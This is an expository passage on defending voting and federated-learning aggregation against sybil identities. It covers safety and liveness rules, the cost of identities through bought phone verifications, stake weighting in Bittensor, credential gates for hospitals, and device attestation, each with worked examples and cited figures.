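So far, each person has had one favourite point, but Yan and Chen (2020), in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces*, consider owners with several real locations, such as a chain of clinics that wants a depot close to all its sites. Suppose the chain has sites at 0, 5 and 5, and other companies have sites at 8 and 9. The leftmost rule puts the depot at 0, a total distance of 10 from the chain's three sites. If the chain reports its first site as 5 instead of 0, the depot moves to 5 and the total falls to 5. The leftmost rule withstands any number of false names when each person has one favourite point, but here the chain can manipulate it without using any.

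Yan and Chen prove that a rule with no information about which reports share an owner can make lying pointless only by outputting the same location every time. If the rule has that information, it can replace each owner's reports with their median and count that median as one vote.

*Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018) mentions that always following one particular voter is another trivial way to resist false names. This works only if nobody else can pass as that voter, so it also requires a way to verify that voter's identity.

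### Falling back on the status quo

A constant output is useless as a voting rule but can be a useful fallback. Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that every vote should include the status quo as an option, because otherwise whoever draws up the list of proposals can rule it out. The status quo for a thermostat is its current setting, and the natural equivalent for a parameter in federated learning is an update of zero.

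*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) uses this fallback to define two goals, safety and liveness. A rule is safe if sybils can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters. A rule that never changes anything is therefore safe, but it isn't live, because a live rule lets the genuine voters change the status quo against the will of the sybils.

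Take a yes-or-no vote with 100 genuine voters and 20 sybils. If all the sybils vote yes, a proposal can get 70 votes with the support of only half of the genuine voters, so a safe rule must require more than 70. If the sybils all vote no instead, more than 70 of the 100 genuine voters have to agree before anything changes. In general, the threshold is s + h/2, and the genuine voters can exceed it only if

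$$h > s + \frac{h}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad s < \frac{h}{2}.$$

This limit is one sybil for every two genuine voters, or one third of all votes. Above it, sybils can veto every change but still can't force one through.

For votes on a number, Shahaf and colleagues compare the result with the median of the genuine votes. A safe rule may move from the status quo towards that median, but not past it or in the other direction. Their rule assumes a limit s on the number of sybils and works as follows:

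1. Take the median of all the votes. If the number of votes is even, add the status quo as an extra vote to break the tie.
2. If the median is above the status quo, remove the s highest votes. If it is below, remove the s lowest.
3. Take the median again, with the same tie-break. If it is still on the same side of the status quo, adopt it. Otherwise, change nothing.

Suppose the status quo is 0, six genuine voters choose −3, −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2, and four sybils choose 10. The median of the ten votes and the status quo is 1, so the sybils have turned a genuine preference for a decrease into an increase. The rule removes the four highest votes, all cast by sybils. The median of the rest is −1, which is on the opposite side of 0 from the first median, so the rule keeps the status quo.

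The rule is safe even if it removes genuine votes and keeps fake ones. Suppose the median is above the status quo. The server removes the s highest votes and takes the median of the h that remain, which are the h lowest votes cast. The genuine median can't be lower than this, because it is the median of some h of the votes, and no set of h votes has a lower median than the h lowest. A safe rule can't move any further from the status quo, since the h lowest votes may be exactly the genuine ones.

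Given s sybils, the rule picks the value closest to the status quo from all the values the genuine median could have. If s is zero, this is the median with a tie-break. If only one vote is assumed to be genuine, it could be any of them, so the rule keeps the status quo when there are votes on both sides of it and otherwise picks the closest vote. In this case, the rule is the false-name-proof rule of Todo and colleagues with α at the status quo.

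In the example, the sybils couldn't force an increase, but they prevented the decrease that the genuine voters wanted. Even if all six genuine voters had voted for −1, the rule would have removed four of their votes as suspiciously low, leaving two against the four sybils. With h genuine voters and s sybils, h − s genuine votes remain in such a case. They outnumber the sybils only if s is less than h/2, which means that sybils make up less than a third of all voters. The same limit applies to yes-or-no votes.

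No voting rule can avoid the limit, because the same ballots can again fit two different situations. If six genuine voters and three sybils cast six yes votes and three no votes, the genuine voters may all have voted yes, in which case a live rule must accept the proposal, or they may have split evenly, in which case a safe rule must reject it.

### Voters who stay at home

In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) add one vote for the status quo for each suspected sybil and then apply the ordinary rule, which is simpler than removing votes. In the example, adding four votes for 0 again gives a result of 0.

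They also ask what happens when some genuine voters don't vote. For yes-or-no votes, they prove that no rule can be both fully safe and live once

$$2s + m \ge a,$$

where a is the number of genuine voters who take part and m the number who don't. In the worst case, all the absent voters would have opposed the change. If the voters who take part are instead a random sample of a large population, m drops out, and the limit is again one sybil for every two active genuine voters.

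In the earlier example, where 50,000 of a million honest phones are available, the absent phones outnumber the available ones by 19 to 1, so no rule can be both safe and live in the worst case, even before any sybil joins. The server's operator then has to assume that the phones currently charging resemble the rest, but phones that charge at night in one country may not resemble phones in another.

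### An attacker is not a voter

False-name-proofness assumes that each participant has a favourite result and wants the outcome to be close to it. This roughly describes a hospital that registers each of its wards as a separate client to make a shared model fit its own patients better. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who wants to ruin the model, because a result that an ordinary voter would dislike doesn't deter them.

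Under the leftmost rule, an attacker with one identity can set a parameter to −1,000,000 by sending that number. The rule is still false-name-proof, because extra identities would not give the attacker any more control, but it is far worse for a federation than the median. The false-name-proof rule with α at zero is much safer, since one attacker can't push a parameter past zero or further from zero than the honest clients would have moved it. But any client can freeze the parameter by sending a value of the opposite sign, and in a large cohort an honest client will usually do so by chance.

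Safety and liveness suit this attacker better, because they make no assumptions about what the sybils want. If a server applied the rule of Shahaf and colleagues to each parameter, with a high enough limit s, sybils could not reverse the direction of the honest median. They could still stop the parameter from moving, and would need fewer identities to do so than to reverse an ordinary median. In the earlier example, 100 honest clients split 54 to 46 in favour of a positive value, and eight sybils could tie the vote under the ordinary median. Under this rule, four could freeze the parameter, because they add four negative votes and the rule removes four positive ones.

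As with the trimmed mean, a high limit hinders training even when nobody attacks. A server that prepares for eight sybils removes eight of the 54 positive values, which leaves 46 on each side, so the parameter doesn't change. Honest majorities often become this narrow late in training, so the rule could halt training early.

Sybils can also choose which parameters to freeze. If the honest median is (1, 1), they might let the first parameter change and block the second. Each parameter is safe on its own, but the model moves in a direction the honest clients didn't choose. Shahaf and colleagues leave votes on several parameters at once to future work.

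Like the trimmed mean, the rule fails if s is set too low. If s had been set for one sybil instead of four in the ten-vote example, the server would have removed only one vote for 10, and the result would have been 1, the same as without any protection. Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating the share of sybils by checking a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles, and adding a safety margin. In an open federation, however, an adversary can register more identities after the check.

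## Making identities scarce or costly

How many identities an adversary registers depends largely on what each one costs. Let c be that price and H the number of honest clients in the pool. Outright control of the median costs about cH, and the bias curve gives the price of pushing a parameter's median by δ:

$$cH\left(2\Phi(\delta/\sigma)-1\right).$$

Suppose there are 10,000 honest clients (H = 10,000) and each identity costs 20 cents. Controlling the whole model then costs about $2,000. If a parameter's honest signal is a tenth of the noise (μ = 0.1σ), about 800 identities, costing $160, give the adversary a 50% chance of reversing that signal in any round. Spending another $40 makes the reversal almost certain. H counts only the honest clients available at the time, so these costs fall when most phones are offline.

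### What a verified account costs

Many online services send a code by text message to check that a new user has a phone. Vendors get round this check by running thousands of SIM cards and selling the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, which the table applies to a federation with 10,000 honest clients:

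| Country of the phone number | Average price | Cost of matching the honest clients | Cost of even odds of a reversal at μ = 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 | $64 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 | $80 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 | $207 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 | $2,580 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 | $3,930 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. But if a server accepts phone numbers from any country, the adversary can buy the cheapest ones. Prices also differ by platform, from a global average of $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. COTSI's *Methodology* gives the price of a typical verification as around 50 cents.

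Some purchased verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Attempts failed mainly because platforms can recognise many virtual phone numbers. If the vendors charged 26 cents per attempt, including failures, each successful verification would cost an average of $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second. A large order might also raise prices, although vendors keep millions of US and UK verifications in stock.

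These prices are for accounts, and a federated learning server may also check the device. Stricter identity checks don't necessarily stop account sales, though. *SecuritySnack*, a report on account sellers by the security company DomainTools, found TikTok accounts that sellers claimed had already passed China's real-name registration.

### One-off and repeated costs

An adversary pays for a phone verification once and can use the account in every round. Over 500 rounds, a 26-cent account costs about a twentieth of a cent per round. If keeping an identity in the pool also costs r per round, S identities cost

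$$S(c + rT)$$

over T rounds. Banning sybils has a similar effect to a repeated cost. If the server detects and removes 1% of them each round, the adversary has to buy about six accounts per place over 500 rounds. At US prices, keeping 10,000 sybils in the pool then costs about $15,600 instead of $2,600.

Repeated costs are much less effective against an adversary who attacks only once. To replace the model in the last round, the adversary needs a majority only in that round, so it incurs the cost r once per identity, unless the server admits only long-standing members.

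Honest clients have to pay any such charge too. If everyone pays the same price, the adversary can match the number of honest clients by spending as much as they do in total. With a $5 registration fee, the adversary would have to pay $50,000 for control, but the 10,000 honest clients would also pay $50,000 between them, and some would leave. A check is more useful when honest clients already have what it requires, such as a phone or a hospital licence, and the adversary has to buy it.

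### When splitting gains nothing

Instead of counting accounts, a server could base votes on a resource that is hard to fake, such as money that participants put down as a deposit, called a stake. Let w(x) be the voting weight of an identity with a stake of x. An owner gains nothing by splitting a stake among several identities if

$$w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_k) \;\le\; w(x_1+\dots+x_k)$$

for every way of dividing it. The table shows the total voting weight that $10,000 buys under five rules:

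| Voting weight of an identity | 1 identity with $10,000 | 100 identities with $100 each | 10,000 identities with $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to stake | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Square root of stake | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + stake) | 9 | 462 | 6,931 |
| Proportional, capped at $100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Of these rules, only weight proportional to stake meets the condition. The square root, the logarithm and the cap give large stakes diminishing returns to keep rich participants from dominating, but this works only if those participants hold their stake under one identity. Under the square-root rule, splitting a stake evenly among k identities multiplies its total weight by √k, an advantage that an honest client with one identity doesn't get.

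A fee for each identity makes splitting less profitable but may not stop it. Under the square-root rule with a fee f, the adversary gets the most votes per dollar by staking f on each identity, so half of its money goes to fees. With $10,000 and a $25 fee, it can run 200 identities with 5 votes each, for a total of 1,000 votes, compared with about 100 for a single identity.

If weights are proportional to stake, the adversary has to match the total honest stake, however many identities it uses. But a clinic with rare data and little money then has almost no influence on the model. The adversary may also get its stake back after the attack, in which case it loses only the interest it would have earned, any fall in the stake's value, and whatever the system confiscates.

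### A working stake-weighted median

Bittensor, a network that pays participants in the cryptocurrency TAO for AI services, takes a stake-weighted median of scores instead of model updates. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), the network had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each devoted to one kind of task and limited to 256 participants. Participants are either miners, who do the task, or validators, who score the miners' work.

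Let $W_{ij}$ be the score that validator i gives to miner j, and $S_i$ the validator's share of the stake. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* defines the consensus score for miner j as

$$\overline{W}_j = \max\Big\{w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i \ge \kappa\Big\},$$

the highest score that validators with at least a share κ of the stake support. The network cuts any higher score down to this level. Each miner's reward then depends on the stake-weighted sum of the scores after the cut.

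Suppose a colluding group holds 45% of the stake and gives its own useless miner a score of 0.9. Honest validators with 25% of the stake give it 0.2, and those with the remaining 30% give it 0.1. With κ at one half, the consensus score is 0.2, because validators with 70% of the stake gave at least that score and those with only 45% gave a higher one. Reducing the group's score to 0.2 lowers the miner's weighted sum from 0.485 to 0.17. Dividing the group's 45% among forty validators would not change this result, but if the group held 50%, its score of 0.9 would not be reduced.

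Bittensor's *kappa* threshold defaults to half of the active stake. Inactive stake doesn't count, so it gives no protection, just as a switched-off phone gives none in federated learning. Only the network's central governance can change the threshold, not the owner of a subnet.

The protection is one-sided because the network leaves scores below the consensus unchanged, according to Learn Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*. If the same group gives an honest miner zero and everyone else gives it 0.4, the consensus score is still 0.4, but the miner's weighted sum is only 0.22. The group also loses earnings, since validators earn less when they don't back miners that the majority scores well.

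An honest majority can also lose its majority over time, because rewards add to stake and therefore to future votes. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, including 64 validators, in which honest participants held 60% of the stake. To keep that share, they had to contribute 60% of the useful work when validators agreed closely on scores, 67% when scores varied moderately and 73% when they varied more. Honest disagreement makes attackers harder to detect, as differences in participants' data do in federated learning.

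All of this assumes that honest participants hold most of the stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together reach 51% of the stake. Their owners may be honest, but an adversary who recruits them or takes over their wallets doesn't need any fake identities. Validators also vote with stake that other people delegate to them, so they can control more votes than their own stake would give them.

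Buying a majority is much more expensive than buying phone verifications. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* puts the combined value of the subnets' own tokens at about $1.4 billion, an average of $11 million per subnet. If those tokens alone determined voting power, half of an average subnet's supply would cost about $5.5 million at the market price. The cost would be higher if the purchase drove up the price, and lower if many holders didn't stake their tokens. Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after Lui and Sun's data end, so the concentration they found may have changed since.

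Lui and Sun, who work at the decentralised-AI company FLock.io, suggest capping each wallet's effective stake at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%, while square-root and logarithmic weights raise it only two- or threefold. These calculations keep the existing wallets fixed, but a cap gives large holders a strong reason to move their excess stake into new ones, as the table of voting weights shows. The limited number of places in a subnet would make this harder, but the cap would still need an identity check to work as intended.

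### Credentials from an accountable issuer

A stake suits participants who have no other way to prove who they are, but hospitals already have licences, and Tertulino and colleagues built an admission system that uses them. An issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, checks a hospital's documents and signs a digital credential with an expiry date. A program on a shared ledger (a record that many computers keep jointly) then adds the hospital's address to the list of authorised participants.

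In each round, the hospital sends a short fingerprint of its update to the ledger and the update itself to the server. The program rejects fingerprints from addresses that aren't on the list, and the server ignores any update without a matching fingerprint.

During training, the gate rejected all 385 of the sybils' attempts to authorise themselves and all 15,785 fingerprints they sent. With the gate in place and fifteen sybils against ten hospitals, averaging reached an AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack. The median behind the gate had an AUC of 0.893 whether there were five, ten or fifteen sybils. The experiment shows that the software works as designed. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that these results hold by construction, because the sybils' updates never reach the aggregation rule.

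The gate doesn't check what an admitted hospital sends. To test this, the researchers reversed the outcomes in the training data of the one or two largest hospitals:

| Hospitals with reversed outcomes | Gate, then averaging | Gate, then median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.893 |

Each figure for these insider attacks is the mean of three runs, and the runs differed widely when the hospitals' updates were averaged. With one bad hospital, two of those runs ended above 0.87 and the third at 0.480. Under the median, two of ten hospitals are a small minority regardless of their size, but they might have done more damage if they had coordinated their updates.

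With the gate in place, an adversary has to take over five of the ten hospitals to force a tie, or get fake hospitals past the issuer. If a false application costs a and the issuer approves a fraction q of them, a sybil costs about a/q. This price holds only while the issuer is honest and careful. An adversary who bribes the issuer or steals its signing key can create any number of fake hospitals for a one-time cost. The ledger would show the false authorisations to all members but wouldn't prevent them. A company that owns twelve licensed hospitals could also have twelve legitimate votes.

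The ledger charges a fee for each fingerprint. Tertulino and colleagues estimate that a round with ten hospitals costs about $28 on Ethereum's main chain and $0.14 on Arbitrum, a cheaper network that posts compressed records to the main chain. That comes to about $2,800 or $14 over 100 rounds. The estimates depend on the prices assumed, and at a twentieth of the assumed fee rate, a round on the main chain would cost $1.41. The fees do not deter sybils, because software can detect that a transaction would fail before sending it, so rejected attempts are free.

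The same issuer could act as an ordinary certificate authority, the kind of organisation that vouches for websites, and the server would admit only clients with a valid certificate. Tertulino and colleagues conclude that this would exclude sybils just as well, with negligible cost and delay. Unlike certificates, the ledger lets members check who was admitted without trusting the server's operator, but they still have to trust the server to combine the admitted updates correctly. Certificates are the simpler choice for hospitals that accept one operator.

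### Checking the device

Phones can provide some evidence about their users, who have no licensing board to vouch for them. Takagi and Hasegawa describe remote attestation, in which a protected part of a processor produces a report containing a fingerprint of the code it is running and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer endorses. Anyone can then check that genuine hardware is running the expected code. In their system, the server contains this hardware, and clients use the report to check that the server handles their updates properly.

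If phones attested to the server instead, each identity could require a genuine phone. The server would also have to recognise a phone that returns under another name, or one phone could attest for a thousand clients. A permanent key in each phone would solve this but make users easier to track. Attackers may also try to redirect the check. Takagi and Hasegawa mention the "cuckoo attack", which tricks a protected program into using a security chip on the attacker's machine instead of the local one.

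An adversary can still buy genuine phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) puts the price at about $25 each. Matching 10,000 honest clients would cost $250,000, almost a hundred times as much as with US phone verifications. A 50% chance of reversing a parameter at μ = 0.1σ would cost about $20,000. The adversary would also have to power, connect and maintain the phones, whereas most honest clients already own and charge theirs.

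Attestation can also limit what each phone sends. If the server accepts only updates that approved code has computed, the adversary can't make up an update and can only feed the code false data. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this a much weaker attack, because many harmful updates don't correspond to any possible data. To send arbitrary updates, the adversary would have to break into the phone's software and avoid detection by services such as Android's SafetyNet.

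### Are large shares of attackers realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on robust aggregation usually assumes far too many attackers. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so compromising 25% of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. They consider at most 0.1% (a million phones) realistic for an adversary who can only feed phones false data, and 0.01% (100,000 phones) for one who controls the updates. They add that anyone with so many compromised phones could make money more directly, such as by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

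At these levels, plain averaging fared better in their experiments than earlier work suggested. The table shows accuracy on handwritten characters, photographs and shopping records:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% feed false data | 0.01% control updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

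A loss of ten percentage points on characters is still serious, but simple defences (limits on update length, a trimmed mean or Multi-Krum) usually kept the loss below one point, even with 1% of clients attacking. According to the bias curve, that share of attackers can shift a plain median by only 0.013σ. Without an attack, however, the median reached 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for averaging.

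These percentages describe compromised phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks sybil attacks, and argue that an operator that finds millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before using federated learning. That advice is reasonable for Google, but because of the assumption, their results can't show how many sybils an open federation would face.

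Their argument about phones that drop out doesn't apply to sybils either. They expect dropouts to affect honest and compromised clients equally, but sybils can stay online all the time. If 5% of a billion honest phones are available at once, a million sybils make up 2% of the available clients rather than 0.1%.

With the same availability, a 10% share of the pool takes about 5.6 million identities. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Mozaffari and colleagues, attackers with a 10% share and no training data cut the median's accuracy to 49%. If a text message were the only check, 5.6 million identities would cost about $560,000 at the average UK price, assuming that vendors could supply so many. If each identity needed a $25 phone, the total would be about $140 million. Whether attackers could realistically make up a large share of such a service therefore depends mainly on whether the operator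 can tell a genuine phone from a program.

High shares are much easier to reach in smaller federations. With 1,000 honest clients, an adversary needs 111 identities for a 10% share, which would cost $29 at the average US price or about $2,800 with real phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also conclude that false training data is "completely ineffective" in federations of organisations, even under plain averaging. The hospital experiment is a counterexample, since one hospital with reversed outcomes lowered the average AUC from 0.872 to 0.746. However, most of that drop came from one run out of three, and the federation had only ten hospitals, of which the bad one was the largest, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues used 50 clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks on the updates themselves unlikely in such federations because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their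 software. A contract makes an attack riskier for a hospital that signs it, but it only helps against sybils if someone checks that each signature belongs to a real hospital.
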